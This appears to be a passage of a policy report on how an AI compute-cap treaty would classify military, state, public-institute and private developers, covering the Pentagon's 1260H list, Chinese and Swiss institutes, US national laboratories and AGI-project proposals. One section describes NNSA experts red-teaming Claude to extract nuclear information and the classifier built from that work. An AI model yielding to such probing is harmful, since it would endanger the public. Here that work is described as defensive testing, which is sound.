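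The list grew from 134 companies and subsidiaries in 2025 to 188 in June 2026, after ten removals, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. That implies 64 additions. A company can leave the list because it changed its name or stopped operating in the United States, so the ten removals were not necessarily corrections of Pentagon mistakes. The list's error rate is unknown because no reliable public count exists of how many companies have petitioned for removal or how many succeeded.

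The main lawsuits give a rough idea of how long a challenge takes.

| Company | Sued | First ruling | Position by the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | January 2021 | March 2021, for Xiaomi | Removed in May 2021 |
| Hesai | May 2024 | July 2025, for the Pentagon | Still listed, despite winning on procedure |
| DJI | October 2024 | September 2025, for the Pentagon | Still listed, with one issue back before the trial judge |
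| WuXi AppTec | June 2026 | August 2026, for WuXi | Pentagon barred from enforcing the listing for now |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | October 2026, for Alibaba on lobbying only | Still listed |

Xiaomi and WuXi won temporary relief within two months. Hesai and DJI waited about a year for a first ruling and about two years for an appeal. By then the Pentagon had published a new list with new reasons, and Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* notes that even a final victory would not affect DJI's June 2026 listing. A developer could finish a training run before anyone decided whether it was exempt, unless the treaty made it wait.

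### Why a treaty could not adopt the list

The Pentagon can maintain this list because it does not need China's agreement. It chooses the criteria, judges the evidence and keeps some of it secret. Congress has allowed it to show classified material to a US judge without showing it to the company. A Chinese official could not check such a decision, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American court's ruling on it. China's Foreign Ministry has already condemned the list as discriminatory.

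The Pentagon uses the list to warn American agencies and companies about potential suppliers, so it loses little if it lists a harmless company. But under a treaty that exempted military developers, the same mistake would free the company from the cap. China could cite the Pentagon's findings and the Commerce Department's memorandum to claim the exemption for Alibaba and Baidu.

Some of the procedure would still be useful. A treaty body could let the other government see and respond to the evidence before deciding on a classification, publish its reasons, and review the classification every year. But defence ministries would object to disclosing secret programmes.

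### The same criteria applied to an American developer

Suppose a US company owned entirely by private investors trains frontier models. It sells the Pentagon access to a model, receives a grant from a Pentagon research programme and runs a joint research project with the Department of Commerce, the nearest American equivalent of China's industry ministry. The table replaces the Chinese bodies in section 1260H with their American counterparts.

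| Criterion | Does the company meet it? |
|---|---|
| The armed forces own or control it | No |
| It has a "close formal or informal association" with the armed forces | Very probably, through the contract |
| It receives assistance through a programme that defence planners began | Yes, through the grant |
| It has an affiliation with the industry ministry, including research projects | Yes, through the joint project |
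| It has premises in a military-civil fusion zone | Possibly, if its offices are in a district that promotes defence work |
| It contributes to the defence industrial base | Probably, if the armed forces use its model in their operations |

The company would count as military solely because of its association with the armed forces. Several real developers are in a similar position, since the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to a congressional report that Asia Times summarises. A treaty that exempted military developers on these criteria would leave out many of the leading American developers as well as Alibaba and Baidu, and its cap would restrain few of the developers it was meant for. If the treaty instead capped military developers and exempted private ones, the same companies would fall under the cap, and Washington would have reason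 to argue that a contract does not make a company military.

American officials could reply that Chinese companies, unlike US companies, cannot refuse government work. That difference may be real, but section 1260H does not test for it, because a company qualifies through its ties to the state whether or not it sought them. A treaty test based on compulsion would require evidence of what happens when a company refuses, and such evidence is rare in both countries.

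Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on Claude, which had become the Pentagon's most widely deployed frontier model, and the government responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. In a court filing, Anthropic (2026) describes two separate designations, one of which a judge in California had already suspended. If Beijing had applied the US list's criteria to American companies, it could have called Anthropic a military company because of its Pentagon contract while the Pentagon was trying to exclude it as a supplier.

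## Publicly funded research institutes that train large models

The Pentagon's list covers companies that do commercial business, but some developers of large models are research institutes that sell almost nothing and are funded mainly with public money. A typical institute's own director and staff choose most of its projects without asking a minister, and it often trains models jointly with companies. It therefore fits poorly into an exemption that classes every developer as either state or private.

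### Three Chinese institutes

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with support from Beijing's city government and China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Its partners included Tsinghua University, Peking University and companies such as Baidu. In 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, then one of the world's largest models by parameter count, with 1.75 trillion. BAAI says it has released about 200 models, with more than 600 million downloads in total (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

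Shanghai's government backed the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which opened in 2020. In February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a model for scientific work with one trillion parameters. The parameters form 512 groups called experts, and the model uses only eight experts, or about 22 billion parameters, at a time, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The laboratory had built an earlier version, Intern-S1, on top of Qwen3, a model Alibaba had trained.

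Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has the clearest public origin. The governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen set it up in 2018 as a "new type of research and development institution", according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. About 410 scientists work there in fields classed as frontier and strategic. Its computing system, Cloud Brain, has helped Huawei and Baidu train language models. The laboratory and Huawei also jointly developed PanGu-α, a 200-billion-parameter model that appeared in 2021.

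### Abu Dhabi and Switzerland

Abu Dhabi's government founded the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in 2020, under the council that oversees the emirate's technology research. TII's largest known model, Falcon 180B, was released in 2023 and has 180 billion parameters. TII is a government institute, but it trained the model on Amazon's chips, through Amazon's commercial cloud. The council later set up a company, AI71, to sell products based on the Falcon models.

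The Swiss model Apertus came out in September 2025. Its developers are two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which is part of ETH Zurich. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,800 languages. They used up to 4,096 chips in Alps, a public supercomputer that also serves climate and weather research. They released the weights, the code and the scripts for preparing the training data, so outsiders can check much of their account.

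Companies helped with Apertus too. University researchers designed the model, and CSCS engineers kept the machine running and rewrote some of the low-level code. But *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) has co-authors from the chipmaker Nvidia and the computer maker HPE, and the team worked with industry partners to fix faults in the system's software. Coles and colleagues say the cost and difficulty of training large models have largely kept that work in the private sector.

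### How far these models are from the frontier

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the main training run of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A common rule of thumb for estimating other models' training compute is about six operations per parameter for each training token. For mixture-of-experts models, only the parameters used to process each token count.

Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Flecto's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), an automated summary of the laboratory's paper, gives 6 trillion tokens for Intern-S1-Pro, so the estimate is 6 × 22 billion × 6 trillion, or about 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This understates the model's total training compute, because the 6 trillion tokens were for continued pre-training, which starts from already trained weights.

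The table compares these figures with those for two private models. Meta published the figure for Llama 3.1, and the research group Epoch AI estimated the one for Grok 4.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro (2026) | Shanghai AI Laboratory | about 0.8 × 10²⁴, continued pre-training only | 0.1 |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | TII | about 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 |
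| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public institutions | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 38 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI | about 500 × 10²⁴ | 74 |

The public institutes are well behind the largest private developers, and the largest private models of 2026 have probably widened the gap. But a strict treaty would still affect the institutes. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Apertus used nearly seven times that much compute and Falcon 180B nearly four times. An exemption for public institutes would matter a great deal under that cap, but very little under one that only the largest companies could reach.

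Peng Cheng may be able to train much larger models soon. According to an unconfirmed report in labindex, an anonymous directory, the laboratory began expanding Cloud Brain in early 2026 towards 16 exaflops, or 16 billion billion operations per second. If it reaches that speed, a 90-day training run using 40% of it could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than was used to train Llama 3.1. However, a machine's advertised speed is often a poor guide to how well it handles a long training run.

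### From Tsinghua to Zhipu

Researchers often take their work from public institutes into companies. Members of a research group at Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, in 2019. Tang Jie, the professor most closely associated with the company, also led the Wu Dao project at BAAI. Yang Zhilin, who also worked on Wu Dao, later co-founded Moonshot AI, another leading developer.

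Researchers from Tsinghua, BAAI and elsewhere published the original GLM language model in 2021. The next year, Tsinghua and Zhipu released GLM-130B, which has 130 billion parameters. University researchers did much of the work, while Zhipu supplied the computing power. Zhipu still uses the GLM name for its own models.

When this public project became private depends on the test. If the test is legal form, it became private in 2019, when the founders registered a company, although Tsinghua and BAAI researchers were still developing the technology two years later. If the test is who pays for the chips, GLM-130B was already a private model in 2022, even though it carried a university's name. Zhipu was plainly a company by January 2026, when it listed its shares in Hong Kong, but investment funds owned by Chinese cities had bought stakes in it by then, so it again had public money, this time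 as investment.

A single training run is easier to classify than the whole project because it has its own staff, budget and machine. Even so, GLM-130B is a mixed case, and an inspector in 2022 would have had to decide whether to classify the run by the university's researchers or by the company's chips.

### Defence work and the US listings

The best evidence of defence work by China's public institutes concerns the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has more than 100 research institutes. *China's Military–Civil Fusion Innovation Ecosystem and Implications for India* (Singh, 2026), using data from McFaul and colleagues, reports that the academy and its institutes won more than 90 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, worth about $20 million. One institute specialises in robotics and has worked on underwater vehicles, and another makes optics for missile guidance, but neither kind of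 work requires a large general-purpose model.

Qiyuan Lab, an AI laboratory in Beijing, has a more obvious military tie. A PLA major general leads it, according to China Brief's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push*. TII also works in fields with military uses, including directed energy, which covers laser weapons.

There is less evidence about the Chinese institutes that train large models. MERICS reports that Peng Cheng hosts one of China's most sophisticated cyber ranges, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, and that the PLA may use it for offensive exercises. The range's creator, Fang Binxing, has called for using AI to make cyberattacks more effective. This makes military use plausible but does not prove it. Peng Cheng's researchers also wrote 556 AI papers with colleagues in Europe between 2017 and 2022, so much of the laboratory's work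 is ordinary open science.

The United States has put Peng Cheng and BAAI on its Entity List, which the Commerce Department keeps separately from the Pentagon's list. Exporters need a licence to send them American technology, which the department presumes it will refuse. A committee from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation threatens US interests. Removal takes a unanimous vote. The committee does not have to give an organisation notice or a chance to respond before listing it, whereas the Pentagon now must under the Hesai ruling.

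Commerce listed Peng Cheng in January 2025 with six other bodies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) gives one set of reasons for all seven, including hypersonic weapons development and support for military-civil fusion. It does not specify which reasons apply to Peng Cheng, so an outsider cannot tell whether the laboratory's AI models were a factor in the decision.

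In March 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) made a more specific accusation, that BAAI and a company on the same floor of its building had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". If true, this would satisfy even a narrow test based on military purpose. But the notice presents no evidence and names no model, contract or military customer.

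BAAI said it was shocked that the United States had listed a "private non-profit scientific research institution" and called the decision baseless, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). It also said that its research is publicly accessible. That is a weak defence against the charge, since an institute can build a model for the military and also publish it. But Commerce, which made the accusation, has not published anything that would let outsiders test it.

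Zhipu's listing shows that such suspicions can persist after a developer leaves a public institution. In January 2025, Commerce listed Zhipu and nine related companies for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. The Federal Register notice (2025) gives Zhipu's address as Building 9 of a Beijing complex, and BAAI has an office in Building 8. Their proximity fits their shared history but is not evidence of military work.

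### Is this the state?

Peng Cheng and the Swiss institutions are useful to compare because few governments would expect a treaty to treat them alike. The table applies the tests from trade law and the law of attribution, and two simpler tests.

| Test | Peng Cheng Laboratory | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS |
|---|---|---|
| Public money pays for most of the training | Very probably | Yes |
| State organ (Article 4) | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |
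| Uses public powers when it trains a model (Article 5) | Probably not | Probably not |
| State-owned enterprise (CPTPP) | Probably not, since research is its main activity | No |
| Trains its general-purpose models for a military purpose | No public evidence | No |

Under the funding test, both are state developers. Local governments set up and funded Peng Cheng, and the Swiss federation pays most of the costs of ETH Zurich and EPFL and appoints their presidents. An exemption for state developers would therefore exempt Apertus from the cap, although the governments that wanted the exemption would mostly be thinking of secret defence programmes. If the treaty capped state developers and exempted companies, it would restrict Apertus but not Grok 4, which took about 74 times as much computation to train.

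The funding test would also need a rule for valuing computing time. The main Apertus training run took about 6 million chip-hours, which would be worth $12 million at a hypothetical price of $2 an hour. But public supercomputing centres usually allocate time to researchers instead of billing them, so a treaty that counted only cash could badly understate the state's contribution. A government could exploit this by giving a company free computing time instead of a grant.

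A test based on military purpose would probably leave out both Apertus and Peng Cheng's language models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues built Apertus to serve more languages and to respect website owners who do not want AI developers to use their text. An army could still download and adapt it, since the weights are public. Peng Cheng's language models also have no known military purpose, even if the PLA does use the institute's cyber range. Drafters could apply the test to the whole institute instead of to each model, but then the range might make everything Peng Cheng trains count as military work, including a commercial model it develops with Huawei.

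BAAI is harder to classify than either, because it calls itself private but was founded with government support. "Private" may refer to its legal registration, which need not show who funds its work, so an inspector applying a funding test would need to see its accounts. BAAI has good reason to call itself private while it contests a US listing, but if a treaty exempted state developers, it could cite its public funding to claim the exemption.

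## US national laboratories and their agreements with AI companies

Sixteen of the US Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories mix public and private even more thoroughly than the research institutes do. The government owns each site, and a company, a university or a group of them runs it under a management and operating contract. (Federal employees run the seventeenth, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.) Several of these contractor-run laboratories now work with leading AI companies. If one of the laboratories trained a model, a treaty with an owner-based exemption would have to specify whether the developer was the government, the contractor or the AI company.

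### Who owns, staffs and directs a laboratory

The arrangement grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Energy Department, wanted to control the production of nuclear material while using industry's expertise. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982) describes several of the resulting contracts. Sandia Corporation, a subsidiary of the manufacturer Western Electric, managed Sandia Laboratories in Albuquerque. The Zia Company did maintenance and other work at Los Alamos.

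The government owned the sites and almost everything on them. When a contractor ordered equipment, ownership passed directly from the seller to the government. The contractors hired and supervised their own staff and ran daily operations under the government's general direction. Sandia needed written approval for any purchase above $100,000. The contractors paid wages and bills from a special bank account that held only Treasury money.

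The two sides shared the benefits of the research. Sandia Corporation took no fee, but it and Western Electric received permanent, royalty-free licences for communications inventions made under the contract, covering the work of most Sandia employees. Since 1980, federal law has generally let universities and other non-profit contractors own their inventions, with exceptions for nuclear weapons work, while the government keeps a right to use them.

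The government owned no part of these contractors but paid for all of their laboratory work. A test based on shareholdings would therefore classify the contractors as private, while a test based on funding would classify that work as the state's.

### Private for tax, federal for other purposes

The US Constitution does not let a state tax the federal government. New Mexico taxed federal contractors' receipts and their use of property, and in 1975 the federal government sued, arguing that most of this was in effect a tax on itself. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for New Mexico. It held that a contractor shares the government's immunity only if the two "cannot realistically be viewed as separate entities", at least for the activity that the state is taxing, and that using federal money and property is not enough to meet this test.

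The government had described the contractors differently for different purposes. It argued that they acted as its agents when they bought equipment, but it denied responsibility for injuries their employees caused and conceded that they might be independent in hiring and daily operations. The Court had once affirmed a ruling that exempted a contractor from a similar tax. That contractor had accepted a fee of one dollar and worked "without hope of gain", whereas Sandia and Western Electric clearly benefited from their contract.

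Two years into the lawsuit, the government and the contractors amended their contracts to call the contractors agents "for certain purposes". The Court saw this as an obvious attempt to strengthen the government's case. It quoted an earlier judge's warning that officials should not be able to move a constitutional line by "changing a few words in a contract". The relabelling failed because a court could look at how the contractors actually worked. The Court added that Congress could extend the immunity by naming particular kinds of contract or programme. Treaty drafters could likewise state expressly how they classify contractor-run laboratories.

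The ruling settles only these contractors' status for state tax purposes. Under Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a training run would be an act of the United States if the Energy Department had instructed a contractor to carry it out, even though New Mexico could tax the contractor as a separate company.

### What each form of agreement gives the government

US national laboratories work with AI companies under several kinds of agreement. One is a memorandum of understanding, which records what both sides hope to do. It usually doesn't commit either side to spend money or transfer intellectual property, so it gives the government no power over a company's training runs.

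In a purchase, the laboratory pays for access to a model or a copy of it. The company normally keeps ownership of the weights, and a licence limits what the laboratory may do with them. Within those limits, the government decides how to use the model, but it does not control how the company trains the next one. If a contract orders a new model, however, its specification can determine what the company trains.

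A cooperative research and development agreement covers joint work. US law lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not money, while the company may also contribute money. The company can obtain an option on an exclusive licence for inventions that laboratory employees make in the project, and the government keeps a free licence for its own use. Both sides agree on a work plan, so the government has a say in any training run that the plan covers, but it gains no authority over the company's other models.

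### OpenAI's models on Venado

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos shared by researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install the model, according to *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (OpenAI, 2025). For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances.

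By August, OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, which the laboratory had moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists studies of ageing plutonium and safeguards against biological threats among Venado's uses. OpenAI had trained o3 before the laboratory installed it, and neither announcement mentions further training on laboratory data. Running the model required a copy of its weights on the government's machine, but hosting a copy does not make the laboratory the model's developer.

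OpenAI's review of use cases suggests that the company kept some influence over how the laboratories used its model. Neither announcement gives the government similar influence over what OpenAI trains.

Venado could also train models. It has 2,560 Nvidia superchips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number formats common in AI training. If the laboratory used the whole machine at 40% of that speed, a training run would take about 11 days to pass the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. In 90 days it could reach about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the main Apertus run used. A laboratory that installs a company's model on such a machine could therefore also train it further.

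### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began with testing. From April 2024, NNSA experts tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests took place in a top secret environment and that Anthropic drew on its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. The experts later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well.

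In 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and potentially dangerous ones. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, generated hundreds of artificial test prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. Using artificial prompts protected the NNSA's secrets and the conversations of Anthropic's users.

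The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous test prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must therefore have been dangerous. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so the test gave only weak evidence of how often the classifier would raise false alarms. Once Anthropic began using it on some of Claude's traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East.

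Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that the classifier is pointless if Claude never learned nuclear secrets in training. That seems too strong, since a capable model might combine public facts in dangerous ways. But her argument draws attention to whose data a model learned from, which matters a great deal once a laboratory trains models on classified material.

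The government helped develop the classifier by supplying the warning signs and checking the results. But the classifier monitors Claude from outside and doesn't change its weights. Anthropic described the cooperation as voluntary and decided for itself whether to deploy the tool. The NNSA's tests might still have influenced how Anthropic trained later models, as any customer's complaints might, but such influence is not direction or control under Article 8.

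### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a much larger programme to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump established it by executive order on 24 November 2025 (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission supports many separate research projects rather than a single national effort to build AGI. The order makes the Energy Secretary responsible for a platform that joins the laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and federal scientific data.

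The order requires the platform to support "large-scale model training" and provide foundation models for particular scientific fields, which implies that the government will help to train models. It leaves ownership of the results to be settled later, through standard research and model-sharing agreements and intellectual property policies that the Secretary must write. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, teams that receive the programme's research awards typically own their inventions, and the government gets a right to use them.

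In December 2025, the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). Most were companies, but they also included XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs prize competitions. Some signatories already had projects with the laboratories, while others had only expressed interest, so signing is poor evidence that a company was developing anything for the government.

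The Department of Energy set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 as a common entry point for companies, universities and government bodies. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships* describes working groups on checking models and on governing and sharing data. Membership brings a company closer to the programme but does not make the government a party to the company's own training runs.

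In July, the Energy Department showed its Genesis Mission platform in a pre-recorded video, and FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that some in the audience were disappointed that the demonstration was not live. The platform's Model Access Gateway lets a researcher choose a company's model, generate a digital key and start work, in effect, "without waiting on procurement". The gateway gives access to finished models, whose weights probably stay on the companies' or cloud providers' machines.

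On the same day, the department announced 278 research projects. Universities led 168 of them, laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The teams can use the companies' models and the laboratories' computers. If a university team used these resources to train a new model, the university would make the decision to train it, the department would pay for it and a laboratory might run the computation.

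In October 2026, 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, reports that Nvidia offered $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. These three pledges make up about 70% of the total. By comparison, a Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work in three Energy Department offices in the 2027 financial year, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the wider Genesis programme.

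These credits complicate a test based on who pays. If a laboratory trained a model entirely on donated credits, a company would have paid for a run that the government chose. A treaty would have to value the credits, as it would free time on public supercomputers, and a supplier's list price may be well above its cost. The programme also uses machines that the department is building with AMD, Oracle and Nvidia.

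### Using a finished model and developing one jointly

The Department of Energy's work with the start-up Arcee is a clearer case of joint development. In August 2026, the department announced that the two would develop Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific research whose weights anyone will be able to download. Universities, companies and laboratories can offer scientific text and code for pre-training, or worked examples and tests for later stages. The department governs the selection of these contributions, with advice from academics, laboratories and industry. The government can therefore influence what the model learns, even if Arcee's engineers carry out the training.

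The Department of Energy also plans to adapt existing models. Its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, promises "tuned" versions of frontier reasoning models for the department and the NNSA. It also describes AI agents built on US companies' best models and lists joint design with industry as a core principle. It does not name the models the laboratories will adapt.

The table compares the collaborations. Where the public documents leave a point open, the entry is an inference.

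| Collaboration | Who trains the model | Where the weights are | Training data | Government say over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | OpenAI | A copy on a classified government machine | OpenAI's | None known |
| Anthropic's classifier | Anthropic | With Anthropic or its cloud providers | Based on the NNSA's warning signs | Advice and checking |
| Models on the Genesis gateway | The companies | Probably with the companies or cloud providers | The companies' | None known |
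| Genesis-Science-1 | Arcee, with the department | Public on release | Arcee's and outside contributors' | Yes, including selection of contributed data |
| Tuned frontier models | A company first, then probably laboratory staff | Unknown | The company's, then probably the department's | Probably, for the later stage |

Whether a collaboration changes a model's weights is a fairly good test of whether the laboratory is developing the model or only using it. Running o3 on plutonium data does not change its weights, however secret the data. Training o3 on the same data would produce a new set of weights, and the laboratory would then arguably be a developer. An exemption based on having a government contract would not distinguish between these cases and could cover every company on the gateway.

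### Further training on classified data

Suppose an AI company pre-trains a base model at its own expense, using 10²⁶ FLOP, and licenses a copy to a contractor-run nuclear weapons laboratory. The Energy Department tells the laboratory to train the copy further on classified results from weapons experiments. The contractor's staff do this on a government-owned computer, using 10²³ FLOP. A run of that size would take Venado a little more than a day.

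| Meaning of "who trains it" | Developer in pre-training | Developer in further training |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the run | The company | The Energy Department |
| Who pays | The company | The Energy Department |
| Who carries out the computation | The company | The contractor, on a government machine |

The last entry is the hardest to classify. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in the tax case, the contractor is separate from the government even though it works at a government site with government money. A treaty that classified training runs by who owns the machine would instead count this as a training run by the state.

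Small changes to the example would alter the table further. If the laboratory's scientists had proposed and approved the run themselves, the contractor would have made the decision. If the AI company had sent engineers with security clearances to carry out the training, the company would be the developer in that sense at both stages, although the state would still have decided on and paid for the second run.

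The finished model therefore has no single developer. The company did 99.9% of the computation, but the remaining 0.1% put the secrets into the weights. If an exemption for state developers covered the whole model because of that last stage, it would also cover a huge pre-training run that the company did for commercial reasons. It would be more sensible to assess each run separately, exempting the classified training while still applying the cap to the base model.

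Engineers can sometimes keep the two stages physically separate too. Some methods of further training leave the base weights unchanged and store the changes in a small additional file, called an adapter. The laboratory could classify the adapter while the company continued to sell the base model. Other methods alter the original weights throughout, so the laboratory would have to keep the whole modified copy secret, even from the company that supplied the model.

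Even if a use-based clause exempted the second run, an inspector would want to check that it was as small as the laboratory claimed. The inspector could work out an upper limit on the run's compute from the size of the machine and the length of the run, without seeing any of the data. On a machine like Venado, for instance, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take nearly four months.

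## Proposals for a government-led AGI project

The US national laboratories work with AI companies on many separate projects, but the companies still decide how to build their largest models. Some people want the government to take charge of that too, in a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. The best-known proposals would leave much of the work to private companies, so an owner-based exemption may be harder to apply than the project's obvious link to the state suggests.

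### Three versions of the idea

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known proposal for a government-led AGI project in 2024, in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less "voluntarily". He argued that no company could keep its models from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, and that no chief executive should command a technology that would at first be the most powerful military weapon.

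Aschenbrenner did not think a government-led project required nationalisation. He thought the government might deal with AI developers as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the cloud companies. He expected a defence project "whether nominally private or not". Formal ownership makes little difference to his argument, but it could determine whether a treaty exempts the project.

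Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts in May 2026. Most of the technical forecasts he examined were holding up, but the companies had not merged and Congress had not provided the trillions. Aschenbrenner's deadline for the project itself had not passed.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) proposes multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. According to Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered*, the commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", which would give the project's orders priority over others. Neither measure would give the government shares in a company or determine who owns the resulting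 models.

The commission does not seem to have worked out the project in detail. Hyperdimensional says the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" apparently appear nowhere else in its 800-page report. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* found no specific funding plans. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, calls the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare".

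The third version would include other countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies to carry out frontier training runs at highly secure sites. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or a single state. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow gradually and only later absorb the remaining projects, so companies could train their own frontier models alongside it for years.

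### The Super Intelligence Force and its mandate

The US government's most prominent step in late 2026 was the "Super Intelligence Force", which is much smaller than its name suggests. President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, announced it on 4 October and appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

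The Force is a temporary task force. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). By the end of that period, on 12 February 2027, the Force is supposed to report to Trump on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do.

At its first meeting, the Force agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". It will also design a system for AI developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). A working group will oversee the voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according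 to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

The Force will also recommend ways to improve the federal response to incidents under existing authorities, according to a newspaper account of the charter cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton has said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would handle enforcement (CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*).

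None of these accounts describes the Force as having power to train a model, buy a company or direct a company's training runs. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that the Force will not operate as an AI research laboratory. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton talks about developers as a regulator would, holding companies responsible if their AI products hack websites. Requiring companies to report such incidents would not make their training runs acts of the state.

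Two related bodies have similarly limited roles. Either could recommend a national AGI project, but neither has a mandate to start one. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to coordinate investigations and prosecutions, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said that "American innovators" would continue to power AI development (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress created in a 2025 defence act, must assess where AI is heading and report by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025).

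### Sabotage and concentrated power

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue against an AGI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think China would try to stop the United States from gaining a decisive lead that would put China at its mercy. China could steal information, disrupt training runs with cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, bomb data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

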